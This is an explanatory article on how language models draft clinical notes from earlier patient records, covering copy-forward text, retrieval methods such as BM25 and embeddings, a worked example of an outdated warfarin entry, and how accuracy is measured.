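# Drafting clinical notes with language models from earlier patient records: methods and reliability

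## Clinical notes, earlier records and the drafting task

In a clinical note, a doctor, nurse or other health professional describes one encounter with a patient, such as a ten-minute clinic visit or a three-week hospital stay. The note records what the patient reported, what the examination and tests found, the clinician's assessment and what should happen next. Notes from every encounter accumulate in the patient's electronic health record, alongside test results, medication lists and orders.

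Hospitals now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for part of this writing. These models can turn a recording of the visit, material from the record, or both into a full note. The note remains a draft until a clinician signs it. The clinician needs to know whether the draft is accurate, and its accuracy depends a good deal on the older notes used to produce it.

### What notes contain and who reads them

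A note's first reader is the next clinician, who needs to know the patient's condition and the plan, but many other people read it too. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021) used audit logs from two Seattle teaching hospitals to count 4,036 viewings of 250 daily notes, an average of 16.1 per note. Nurses told the researchers that they used the notes to follow the plan and to talk with families. Some doctors saw the notes they wrote as reminders to themselves, while others saw them as billing documents. Insurers, hospital lawyers and quality inspectors also read notes, and each group wants something different from them.

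Most clinicians learn to write notes under four headings: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan (SOAP). StatPearls (2024), an online reference work for clinicians, credits the format to Larry Weed, who devised it about half a century ago. The subjective part records what the patient reports, including the complaint, such as stomach pain, its history, past illnesses and often current medicines. The objective part records what others can observe or measure, such as tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen, vital signs, laboratory results and scans. In the assessment, the clinician uses both to reach a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible ones. The plan sets out tests, treatment, referrals and advice. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* gives an example in which a patient reports headache and poor sleep, and the examination finds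 normal vital signs and tender temples. The clinician concludes that stress and lack of sleep are the likely cause, and recommends a painkiller and a regular bedtime.

StatPearls points out that the scheme leaves out time, a gap that matters to anyone who drafts from older records. None of the scheme's four headings requires the writer to record how a problem has changed since the last visit or whether the last plan worked.

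A progress note is the entry a clinician makes at a follow-up visit or on each day of a hospital stay. On the wards that Payne and colleagues studied, the template covered, in order, the day's events, problem list, allergies, medicines, examination, laboratory results, imaging, and assessment and plan. The average note had 886 words, about 500 of them in the assessment and plan. At the end of the stay, a clinician writes a discharge summary to tell the family doctor or the next hospital why the patient came in, what the diagnoses were, which medicines the patient left with and what follow-up remains. Its central part, the hospital course summary, condenses days or weeks of progress notes into a few paragraphs.

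### Why writers go back to earlier notes

Much of the content of a clinical note is older than the encounter it records. The date of an operation, the reason a colleague stopped a drug and the size of a lung nodule on last year's scan often have to come from earlier records because patients cannot supply them. In *Clinical documentation*, Mamykina, Vawdrey and colleagues (2012) observed 11 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) during 96 note-writing sessions. The residents kept switching between writing, looking through patient data and updating the plan, and the researchers concluded that note-writing is fundamentally synthesis. *Documentation as composing*, an observational study of trainees, found that writing before the encounter helped them focus on what was already known.

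*National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports that American outpatient physicians spend 2.3 hours on documentation and 1.1 hours on reviewing charts for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. The length of patient records would justify more time on review. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found that the median patient record at Penn Medicine, a large health system in Philadelphia, was 4,285 words long. A doctor with ten such patients in a day would have at least 85 single-spaced pages to read.

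Doctors do not read all of a patient's earlier records. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, used audit logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to an academic eye clinic in Oregon. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit, usually the latest, and in 51.6% of visits they opened no earlier note from their own clinic. Technicians read somewhat more and usually started the new note. These figures probably do not carry over to general practice, because eye doctors follow a small set of problems in each patient and templates already pull some of the history onto the page. Still, much of the history goes unread, and software that can search all of it could help.

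### Copied text and longer notes

The quickest way to bring history into a new note is to copy it. Most record systems let a clinician paste in a passage, and some can carry a whole earlier note forward for editing. Copy-forward is the general name for both.

Steinkamp and colleagues measured duplicated text in every note that Penn Medicine staff wrote about adult patients from 2015 through 2020, more than 104 million notes on almost two million people. Their program marked any ten consecutive words as duplicated if the same sequence appeared earlier in that note or in an earlier note on the same patient. By this measure, 50.1% of some 33 billion words were duplicates. Of the duplicated text, 54.1% came from the same author and the rest from somebody else. The method probably undercounts duplication because it misses paraphrase. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2%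 in notes from 2020, but the real rise may be smaller. The collection starts in January 2015, so text copied from 2014 notes would have counted as new.

Notes also grew longer. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from Oregon Health & Science University and found that median length rose 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Where the same author had written the patient's previous note, the median share of text identical to that note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. They use the common term "note bloat" for this lengthening with repetitive or unhelpful text. In 2018, templates, which insert stock phrases and import lists and results, supplied 55.9% of the average note, while clinicians typed 29.4% and copied 14.7%.

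Copying accounts for more of the text in hospital notes. *How Original?*, a conference abstract on 23,630 notes by 460 hospital doctors and medical students, found that the average note was 18% typed, 50% copied and 33% imported. The later journal letter, *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), had slightly different figures: 18%, 46% and 36%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UCSF Medical Center study*. Copying has since increased in at least one intensive care unit, where Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, found that copied text in residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the part that residents typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%.

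Copied text can become outdated. Payne and colleagues found the plan "will obtain MRI" in a note that already contained the MRI results. Physician reviewers in that study compared notes from consecutive days and saw some risk in the preserved text in 23 of 88 pairs, and in 5 of 29 in a second round. Most of the risk was minimal, and none was major. In a study by Grattan and colleagues, one reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 intensive-care notes against orders, test results and medication logs, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). Of these errors, 61% were omissions of something that had happened, 28% contradicted what staff had done, such as listing a sedating drug as on hold while the patient was still receiving it, and 11% were statements that had been true when first written. The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, because Payne's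 reviewers judged how dangerous the text was, while Grattan's reviewer counted every mismatch, in patients whose condition can change within hours. Neither sample is large, but a program that treats such notes as fact will take in some errors.

Clinicians keep copying even though they know about the problem. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students, all of whom said that copying can bring errors into notes; one faculty member also called the tools "a survival mechanism". Billing also encourages copying. A surgeon in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less". Steinkamp and colleagues see a more basic cause in the convention that every encounter and every author needs a separate document, so a fact that stays true for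 years has to be copied to stay visible. They also found that telephone notes repeat little but add only 42 new words each on average, so a reader has to open about a dozen to collect 500 words of new information. A ban on copying would leave the history scattered across hundreds of short entries.

### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt, it estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the note is complete. These pieces are called tokens, which *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* defines as the smallest units a given model can read: words, parts of words or single characters. The procedure itself does not look up facts. A model may write "no known allergies" because those words often appear at that point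 in a note. Whether they are true of this patient depends on whether the prompt contained the information and whether the model used it.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words, and clinical shorthand averages more. At the rate for ordinary English, the median Penn Medicine record is about 6,000 tokens, and the average record, at 16,826 words, is a little over 22,000. Current models can easily accept records of either length. The longest record in the collection had 6.6 million words, or nearly nine million tokens, far more than current models usually accept.

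Retrieval-augmented generation is one way around the limit. Software cuts the notes in the record into chunks, short passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. When a clinician needs a draft, a search picks out the chunks that seem most relevant. For a patient with swollen ankles, these might be the last cardiology letter and a comment on kidney function. The software adds them to the prompt with material from the current encounter, and the model writes the note from them. The passages and data in the prompt are the evidence for the draft. If the search misses a passage, the model writes without it.

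### Four kinds of error in a draft

For example, a model might draft a note for a 70-year-old woman's clinic visit from two earlier notes and that day's conversation. The March note lists warfarin, a blood thinner. In the June note, a cardiologist replaced warfarin with a newer drug, apixaban, and recorded a fall at home. The conversation was only about her ankles. The draft could go wrong in several ways.

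| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | A claim that the evidence does not bear out | "She takes her apixaban every day." (The June note records only the prescription.) |
| Hallucination | An unsupported statement that the model invented | "Her mother died of a stroke." (The evidence contains nothing about her mother.) |
| Outdated statement | A claim that was true at a prior encounter, written as if true now | "She takes warfarin." |
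| Omission | A clinically relevant fact that was available and is missing from the draft | The draft contains no mention of the fall. |

Hallucinations are only one kind of unsupported statement. In the apixaban line, the model claimed more than a real prescription supports. Outdated statements are hard to catch because a reviewer checking "She takes warfarin" will find a matching passage in the March note. Omissions leave no sentence to check. Reviewers who count such errors often split a draft into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check individually. For example, "She takes apixaban and had a fall in June" contains two atomic claims.

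### Three kinds of tool

An ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts a note from the conversation. A basic one has no access to the patient's record, so the draft will omit a past operation that nobody mentions. This separation also has a benefit, since *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in notes that clinicians wrote with such a scribe. The researchers did not assess whether the notes were accurate.

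Record summarizers use stored notes, results and lists to give the clinician an overview, usually before the visit. The summary is separate from the note, but a clinician who reads a mistake in it can repeat that mistake in the note.

In record-based drafting, the model writes a single note from the current encounter and material in the patient's record. Hospital course summaries rely almost entirely on the record, since a hospital stay produces many documents but no single conversation to transcribe. A record-based tool can supply the history that an ambient scribe lacks, but it can also carry over outdated plans and copied mistakes from older notes. Once a clinician signs the note, the model's text becomes source material for the next draft.

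### Products in use in 2026

Epic, the largest vendor of electronic health records in the United States, sells a scribe and a summarizer and has begun to combine them. In 2024 it held more than 42% of the country's acute care hospital market and nearly 55% of the beds, according to a Klas Research report that MedTech Dive cites. Its rivals in note drafting include Microsoft, the startups Abridge and Ambience, and Oracle Health, another record vendor.

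In February 2026 Epic released AI Charting, part of Art, its family of AI functions for clinicians. The tool listens during the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders for the clinician to approve. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reported that at least seven organizations were using it on the day of the release, and quoted Epic's vice president Corey Miller describing it as "more of a passive scribe" for now. Miller also said early users spent about 26% less time on after-hours documentation, which is the company's own estimate. According to Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026), Houston Methodist became the first organization to use the tool for bedside nursing in March, by which time it was called Chart with Art.

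Insights, the summarizer in the same family, condenses the patient's chart before a visit. Epic put its use at more than 16 million times a month in February 2026, nearly three times the November 2025 figure. That number, which the trade press repeated from the company, doesn't measure accuracy; researchers have measured the errors in Insights summaries separately. A spokesperson also told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's AI scribe goes live*) that 85% of Epic's customers were live with its generative AI, but that figure includes billing and patient-messaging tools, so it is a poor guide to how many notes begin as drafts.

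Miller told MedTech Dive that clinicians have to review AI Charting's notes and suggested orders before the orders go through. Epic and its customers track how many changes clinicians make to the drafts, but few edits may mean either that a draft was good or that the clinician read it in a hurry.

On August 3, 2026, four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using Epic's Ergo Visit, which combines chart summaries with note drafting. Before the appointment, the clinician gets a summary of the record with each point linked to its source note. During the conversation, the software listens, brings up chart information that may be useful, and drafts the note. Clinicians can also ask Art questions while it is charting, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). One Ochsner doctor used the summary to find out whether anyone had tested a patient with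 persistent stomach pain for cyclospora, an intestinal parasite. The pilot was still small that month, with five physicians outside Ochsner, according to Hughes (2026) in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*. Epic's announcement does not specify how much of the older record goes into the note itself.

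## Finding the relevant evidence in the record

Commercial drafting tools are hard to inspect from outside, so the clearest descriptions of retrieval from patient records come from research systems. Keerthana and Gupta (2025) describe one such system, CLI-RAG, which writes a progress note from the other documents of the same hospital visit. They built it with MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records in which only 8.56% of visits have a progress note. CLI-RAG searches 15 types of note, including nursing notes, radiology reports and consultations, and passes what it finds to a language model. Many other systems follow similar steps, and evidence can be lost at each one.

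### From notes to chunks

The first step is to clean the notes exported from the record system, which contain de-identification markers, fragments of code from the screen, odd bullets and stray line breaks. CLI-RAG removes these and rewrites loose blocks of numbers as name-value pairs, so a white-cell count becomes "WBC: 17.5". It also gives section headings a uniform format, because the next step depends on the headings.

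The program then cuts each note at its headings, such as History of Present Illness or Assessment. If a section is too long, the program cuts it again by number of characters, overlapping neighbouring pieces so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one. Text without a recognisable heading goes into chunks marked "Unlabeled", which the model later receives under the title "More Information". *DENSE* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025), a follow-up that reuses the method, gives the chunk size as about 3,000 characters, with an overlap of 300.

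According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), large chunks supply context but also irrelevant text, while small ones are easier to find but may lack the context needed to understand them. One technique in that paper is to search small chunks and then give the model the longer passage around each match. In clinical notes, splitting the text in the wrong place can reverse its meaning. For example, a list that starts "Patient denies fever, cough, chest pain" may run to twenty symptoms, and a chunk that begins halfway down includes symptoms without the word "denies".

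Embedding models, which turn chunks into a searchable form, also have a maximum input length. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, Ali, Strachan and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 200 patients who had had weight-loss surgery, and 7.75% of their chunks exceeded their model's limit of 512 tokens. Cutting the text into shorter overlapping windows made no difference to the results, so they probably lost little by exceeding the limit. However, a 3,000-character chunk of ordinary English is about 750 tokens, so most full-length chunks of that size would exceed such a limit.

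Preparation can also remove whole notes. Ali and colleagues excluded all notes under 250 characters, treating them as fragments. That is about 40 words, roughly the amount of new text in an average telephone note at Penn Medicine. A doctor who stops a drug over the phone may write less, so this cutoff could exclude the note.

Finally, the program attaches metadata to each chunk: the patient, admission, visit date, note type, section, and position within the section. It can then use this metadata to restrict a search to one patient or one type of note, and to put the chunks back in their original order before the model reads them.

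### Scoring a chunk by meaning and by words

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. CLI-RAG computes one for every chunk in advance and one for each query. It compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

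Here q is the query's list and c is the chunk's. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" share no words, but a good embedding model places them close together.

BM25, a much older method from search engines, only looks at words:

$$\text{BM25}(q,c)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{L_c}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

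For each query word t, f is the number of times it occurs in the chunk, N the number of chunks in the collection, and n the number of chunks that contain the word. The logarithm gives rare words more weight, so "warfarin" counts for far more than "patient". The fraction grows with repeated mentions, though by less each time, and shrinks if the chunk's length L is above average. The constants k₁ and b control these effects, and their common defaults are 1.5 and 0.75.

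CLI-RAG adds the two scores in a weighted sum. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) gives the general form:

$$s(q,c)=\alpha\,\cos(q,c)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{BM25}_{scaled}(q,c)$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so the program must first rescale them to between 0 and 1, for instance by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Keerthana and Gupta do not report the α they used.

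Tests on clinical text show why a system would use both scores. In *CliniQ*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut 1,000 MIMIC-III discharge summaries into 100-word chunks and searched them for the names of diseases, procedures and drugs. GPT-4o judged which chunks were relevant and how each one expressed the term, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two senior medical students. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for searches within a single summary. A search scores 100 if the first relevant chunk is at the top of the list, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

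| How the chunk expresses the term | Example | BM25 | Best embedding model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "hypertension" for hypertension | 83.9 | 87.7 | 94.3 |
| Synonym | "high blood pressure" for hypertension | 44.8 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Abbreviation | "RA" for rheumatoid arthritis | 38.6 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Subtype | "acute tubular necrosis" for acute renal failure | 42.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 |
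| Implied | "amlodipine" for hypertension | 36.3 | 59.6 | 56.9 |

The combined method merged the rankings of BM25 and two embedding models, and did best where the exact words mattered. For drug names, however, BM25 alone ranked relevant chunks higher than any other method, including the combined one, when Zhao, Chen and colleagues searched all 1,000 summaries at once. A drug is often a single word in a long medication list, so an embedding of the whole list may retain little information about it.

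Results on whole patient records conflict on whether BM25 or embedding search works better alone. Ali and colleagues tested 1,000 questions, each with one designated source chunk. BM25 placed that chunk in the first ten results for 43.7% of questions, compared with 37.9% for embeddings. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, found the opposite with BRIE, a set of 508 questions about Stanford patients. In their tests of three cheaper language models, answers written from embedding search results contained about ten percentage points more of the expected facts than answers written from BM25 results. The embedding model may be one reason for the difference, since Ali and colleagues used one trained on biomedical literature, and general-purpose models beat medical ones in CliniQ. The studies also measured success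 differently, since the first checked whether the search found the right chunk and the second checked which facts appeared in the answer.

### Searching across note types, then within one

CLI-RAG searches in two rounds. The global round runs a prepared list of questions, such as "What symptoms did the patient report?" and "What procedures were performed?", against every chunk with the right patient and visit date, whatever the type of note. The results show which types of note contain useful material. The local round searches each of those types separately, using questions suited to it, such as "What is today's clinical assessment?" for progress notes. This way, a radiologist's two-line conclusion is not ranked against pages of nursing notes.

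In both rounds the program then compares the retrieved chunks with each other, again by cosine similarity, and drops near-duplicates. It ranks the chunks by the weighted sum, and a final reranking step moves up those that contain words from a handmade list of symptoms. A line about a stopped drug may contain no such word, in which case this step would not move it up. In the global round as described, the initial search uses only embeddings. If BM25 is applied only afterwards, it can reorder the chunks but cannot recover one that the initial search missed.

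Ali and colleagues used a trained reranker instead of a word list. Their model reads the question and a chunk together, which takes longer than comparing two stored lists of numbers, so they ran it only on a shortlist of up to 60 chunks per question. It raised the share of questions with the right chunk in the top ten from 46.6% to 60.6%. For 222 of the 1,000 questions, the right chunk was not on the shortlist, so no reranker could have helped. The shortlist probably missed the needed fact less often than that, because another chunk on it may have contained the same fact.

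### A stopped drug and its copies

Copied text can also do harm, as another invented patient shows. In March, a clinic note includes the line "on warfarin". In June, the patient is hospitalized with a bleed, and the discharge summary records that the doctors stopped warfarin. In September, a clinician copies the March line into a new note. On September 25, a program searches the record with the query "Is the patient on warfarin?" and has room for two chunks. CLI-RAG would not compare these notes, because its filter limits each search to one visit date, but a tool that drafts from the whole record must compare them.

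Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Suppose these have three: (2, 1, 2) for the query, (2, 1, 1) for the March chunk, (1, 2, 2) for June and (4, 2, 3) for September. The cosine similarity of the query and the March chunk is (4 + 1 + 2) / (3 × 2.45) = 0.95.

For BM25, suppose the record has 200 chunks with an average length of 100 words, and "warfarin" occurs once in each of these three chunks and nowhere else. The program ignores the query's common words. The logarithm is ln(1 + 197.5/3.5) = 4.05. The March chunk has 40 words, so with the default constants its score is 4.05 × 2.5 / 1.825 = 5.55. The June chunk has 120 words, since it also covers the bleed and its treatment, and the September chunk has 50. Chunks without the word score 0, so rescaling divides each score by the highest, 5.55. The weight α is 0.5.

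| Chunk | Content | Cosine | BM25 | BM25, rescaled | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March note | On warfarin | 0.95 | 5.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| June discharge summary | Warfarin stopped after a bleed | 0.89 | 3.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| September note | On warfarin (copied) | 0.99 | 5.23 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The March and September chunks score highest. If the program keeps only the two highest-scoring chunks and then removes duplicates, it drops one of these because they are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99. That leaves an empty place, but the program has already discarded the June summary. The model receives a single piece of evidence, "on warfarin", and will probably write an outdated statement that agrees perfectly with its source.

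If the program removes duplicates before the cut, the March and September chunks count as one. The June chunk, with a similarity of 0.82 to March and 0.87 to September, is different enough to be kept, and it takes the second place. Changing α would not have brought it in, because the June chunk comes last on both scores.

It also matters which copy the program keeps. If it keeps the March copy, the model gets "on warfarin" in March and the stop in June, and can work out that the patient no longer takes the drug. If it keeps the September copy, the stop comes first and "on warfarin" follows three months later, as though a doctor had restarted it. Keerthana and Gupta do not specify which copy CLI-RAG keeps. In building BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues kept only the most recent mention of each copied fact. This avoids counting a fact twice, which is sensible, but here it would select the September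 copy. Always keeping the oldest copy is not safe either, because a doctor who restarted warfarin might also write "on warfarin".

Ali and colleagues avoided the problem of the cut by removing duplicates before they searched. They deleted 7,925 chunks, a tenth of the total. But their rule only caught chunks that were identical apart from capitals and spacing, so it would have missed the September chunk, which had ten extra words.

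### Dates that the similarity score ignores

Neither cosine similarity nor BM25 takes account of when someone wrote a note. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) illustrates this with a cancer patient who has moved from pembrolizumab to a combination of two other drugs. For the query "What is Patient A's current status?", the old treatment and the current one both get a similarity of 0.8. The paper's remedy is to multiply the similarity by a freshness weight:

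$$\text{freshness}=e^{-(\text{age}/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

The shelf life τ is how long a kind of fact usually stays true, and κ sets the shape of the weight's decline with age. The current treatment is 10 days old and has a shelf life of 98 days, so its weight is 0.90 and its final score is 0.72.

This remedy fails when old text is copied into a newer note. Suppose that in the warfarin example the September note is 10 days old, the June summary 98 and the March note 196. With the same shelf life and κ = 1, the weights are 0.90, 0.37 and 0.14, and the combined scores become 0.87 for September, 0.29 for June and 0.13 for March. The June summary is now selected, but the outdated line in the September note has three times its score and a later date, because the program uses the age of the note and not the age of the statement, which is six months old.

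Another idea is to reserve some of the retrieved items for each period of the record. Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026), in *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, construct a case in which six follow-up notes repeat a cancer diagnosis, one report confirms it and one scan suggests that it has progressed, so a plain similarity search may return mostly the six notes. They then tested two approaches on real records of patients with lung or prostate cancer, asking a model to date 11 milestones, such as the start of a treatment. The model dated 39% of them when given the 50 most similar items for each query. It dated 54% when given up to 15 items from every three-month window, but it also read about ten times as much material.

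A smaller test, on five patients, compared methods using the same number of items. With 50 items per patient, choosing items spread evenly over time covered 95% of the periods that had any data, while choosing by similarity alone covered 48%. The model did not date more milestones as a result. It dated between 22% and 29% of them across all the methods and amounts that Sahoo and colleagues tried, and no method was consistently best. Nobody had checked the dates against an expert's timeline, so even the larger gain in the first test may include wrong dates. Five patients are too few to rule out a benefit from spreading items over time, but a search that covers a period with few records may still miss the one item that matters.

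A third option is to record when a fact stops being true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a non-clinical memory system for AI agents in which each fact has a start date, an end date and a pointer to whatever replaced it. Ordinary searches return only the facts that are valid now, and the old ones remain available for questions about the past. An earlier version merged near-duplicates to save space and answered questions worse because merging lost details. In a patient's record, the software would have to recognise "warfarin stopped" as the end of "on warfarin", and the September line as a copy rather than new information.

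### Denied symptoms and abbreviations

Notes contain many statements about what a patient does not have, and these are worded much like their opposites. "Denies chest pain" contains every word of "chest pain", so BM25 gives it full credit, and embeddings of the two phrases tend to be close. *NSIDDx* (2026), a design for diagnostic software, reports the same confusion in a program that matches symptoms to terms in a standard vocabulary. In 26 cases, the program turned a symptom the patient had denied into a positive finding. A denial of coughing up blood became "Hemoptysis", the medical term for coughing up blood, and "no remarkable family history" became a hereditary intolerance of fructose.

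A clinician who asks about chest pain wants the note that rules it out, so a search should return it. Errors arise if a chunk boundary has separated "denies" from "chest pain" or if software treats any match as evidence that the patient has the symptom.

Abbreviations cause misses and false matches. A word search for "rheumatoid arthritis" misses a note that uses only "RA", and a search for "RA" also finds "room air", which clinicians write beside oxygen readings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tried adding synonyms and subtypes from a large medical dictionary to each query. The BM25 score rose from 44.8 to 53.1 for synonyms and from 42.8 to 51.2 for subtypes, but stayed at about 38 for abbreviations. Embeddings handled abbreviations much better than BM25 did, though not as well as they handled synonyms.

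### Evidence in the wrong place

Searching within one type of note depends on accurate labels. For DENSE, Keerthana and Gupta went through 2.4 million MIMIC-III notes and found more than 800 different descriptions in the category "Physician" alone, some misspelled, such as "Physican". Another 822,000 notes, in a category for miscellaneous nursing notes, had no description except "Report". They sorted all the notes into 16 types by matching patterns in the labels, with a leftover category for notes that fitted nowhere. If a cardiologist's consultation lands in that category, a local search of consultations will not find it. A global search still can, but it ranks the consultation against every other chunk of the visit.

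Other facts are not in the notes. A doctor may cancel a warfarin order without mentioning it in a note, and CLI-RAG does not search orders or medication lists. BRIE also covers only notes, and Cahoon and colleagues name laboratory results, medications and vital signs as the data to add next.

If everything goes into one index, a few important sentences could easily get lost among routine measurements. The 140 cancer patients in the collection that Sahoo and colleagues drew on had about 15,000 notes and reports but more than 1.2 million structured entries. A program can instead look up the table directly. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which is about checking notes against structured data, gives the model a tool that returns the status of an item, such as a drug, over a chosen period. If the time in a note is vague, the tool searches from a day before the likely date to a day after. If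 someone had updated the warfarin order, this lookup would show that it ended in June, even if many notes repeat the March line.

### Queries that someone wrote in advance

The query in the warfarin example named the drug, which made retrieval easier. CLI-RAG's prepared questions are more general, covering topics such as symptoms and procedures. They suit the usual contents of a progress note, and asking the same questions for every patient makes the results easy to compare. But if an important event was unexpected, such as a bleed three months ago at another clinic, there may be no question that closely matches it.

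Sahoo and colleagues also wrote their 13 queries in advance, on subjects such as chemotherapy, pathology and side effects. Separate queries are more likely to retrieve rare kinds of evidence, because a single broad query would favour whatever the record repeats most. The researchers did not test whether 13 queries work better than one. If a cancer patient had a new and unrelated problem, the evidence for it would have to be retrieved by a query on a broad subject such as comorbidities.

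Alternatively, the model can write queries as it goes. *EHR-RAG* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model the clinical question, the earlier queries and the evidence so far. The model then either answers "ENOUGH" or writes one more query, of at most 15 words, for something important that is still missing. The prompt defines "enough" as covering all the major aspects that the question would typically require, so the model may stop before it finds an unusual but relevant fact.

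Cahoon and colleagues let models search step by step and decide when to stop, but the models' answers contained no more of the expected facts than answers from a single embedding search. On questions that needed facts from several encounters, the step-by-step method scored 20 percentage points lower than on simpler questions, and the single search scored 13 points lower. The step-by-step models could search only by keyword, which may explain part of the gap.

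### What researchers measure

Most studies of retrieval in health care do not measure retrieval by itself. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (August 2026), Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies and found that only 47 assessed the search results separately from the model's text. The rest, like the CLI-RAG study, judged only the final text. If that text does not mention the bleed, a reader cannot tell whether the search missed it or the model left it out.

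Of the 47 studies, 32 reported recall (the share of all relevant chunks that the search found) and 23 reported a form of precision (the share of retrieved chunks that were relevant). Eight used mean reciprocal rank, and six used normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for relevant chunks near the top of the list.

None of these measures would catch the warfarin error if "relevant" means that a chunk is about warfarin. The search that returned the March and September chunks and the one that returned the March and June chunks both have a precision of 100%, a recall of two out of three and a perfect reciprocal rank. To tell them apart, someone has to label which chunk is still true, or test what happens when the evidence conflicts. Zhao, Miao and colleagues found only nine studies that evaluated how a system handles contradictions.

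In 119 of the 157 studies, the system searched public sources, such as guidelines and medical literature, at least in part, and only 21 studies explicitly used health records. Guidelines seldom contain several versions of the same sentence with different dates, as patient records can. Even CliniQ, which uses real discharge summaries, has programs search either one summary or those of many patients together, so it cannot test whether a program finds evidence from the right time in one patient's history. Of the 157 studies, 140 took place entirely offline, away from clinical work.

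BRIE is closer to the drafting task because its questions concern patients with at least 100 earlier notes and the answers may be years old. Cahoon and colleagues point out that their score weights every fact equally, so missing a bleed lowers it no more than missing a detail of an old scan.

Ali and colleagues measured the search and the answers separately. When the designated chunk was among the ten the model received, 63.4% of answers were correct, compared with 25.9% when it was not. They used the same model to write and grade the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap is large. Even when the search succeeded, 222 of the 606 answers were wrong.

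## Selected passages or the whole record

In the warfarin example, the search left out the one passage that mattered. A designer can avoid that risk by skipping the search and putting the whole record in the prompt. Until recently this was rarely possible. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, accepts about 4,000 tokens, fewer than the median Penn Medicine record contains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, accepts a million.

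### Stanford's ChatEHR

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the first months of ChatEHR, a tool Stanford Medicine built on the whole-record principle. A clinician opens it inside a patient's record and chooses the types of data and the time range. The software loads that material, often several years of it, into the model's prompt, and the clinician asks questions or requests a summary. If the material exceeds the context window, the software splits it into parts that the model processes in parallel, so a prescription and its cancellation could end up in different parts.

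Giving the model the whole record improves coverage. One pilot user of ChatEHR had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without reaching a diagnosis more specific than "malignant neoplasm of uncertain differentiation". ChatEHR found another institution's diagnosis of a specific carcinoma, which specialists then confirmed. A prepared list of queries might have missed that diagnosis.

Clinicians asked for summaries more than anything else. Shah and colleagues ran an automated check on 719 summaries from September to December 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 had no support in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. In a sample from the earlier pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. The study has no figure for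 retrieval on the same requests, so it can't show whether selected passages would have produced fewer errors. The checking program compared each claim only with passages it had retrieved, so it may have flagged some claims that had support elsewhere in the record.

### Length, price and waiting time

Some records are far longer than the Penn Medicine average of about 22,000 tokens. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, randomly sampled 1,000 patients from Stanford's hospital and its affiliated maternity unit. These patients had 435,797 notes, and the paper's figures imply an average of about 465,000 tokens per patient. Stanford is a referral centre, and a few very long records probably raise the average.

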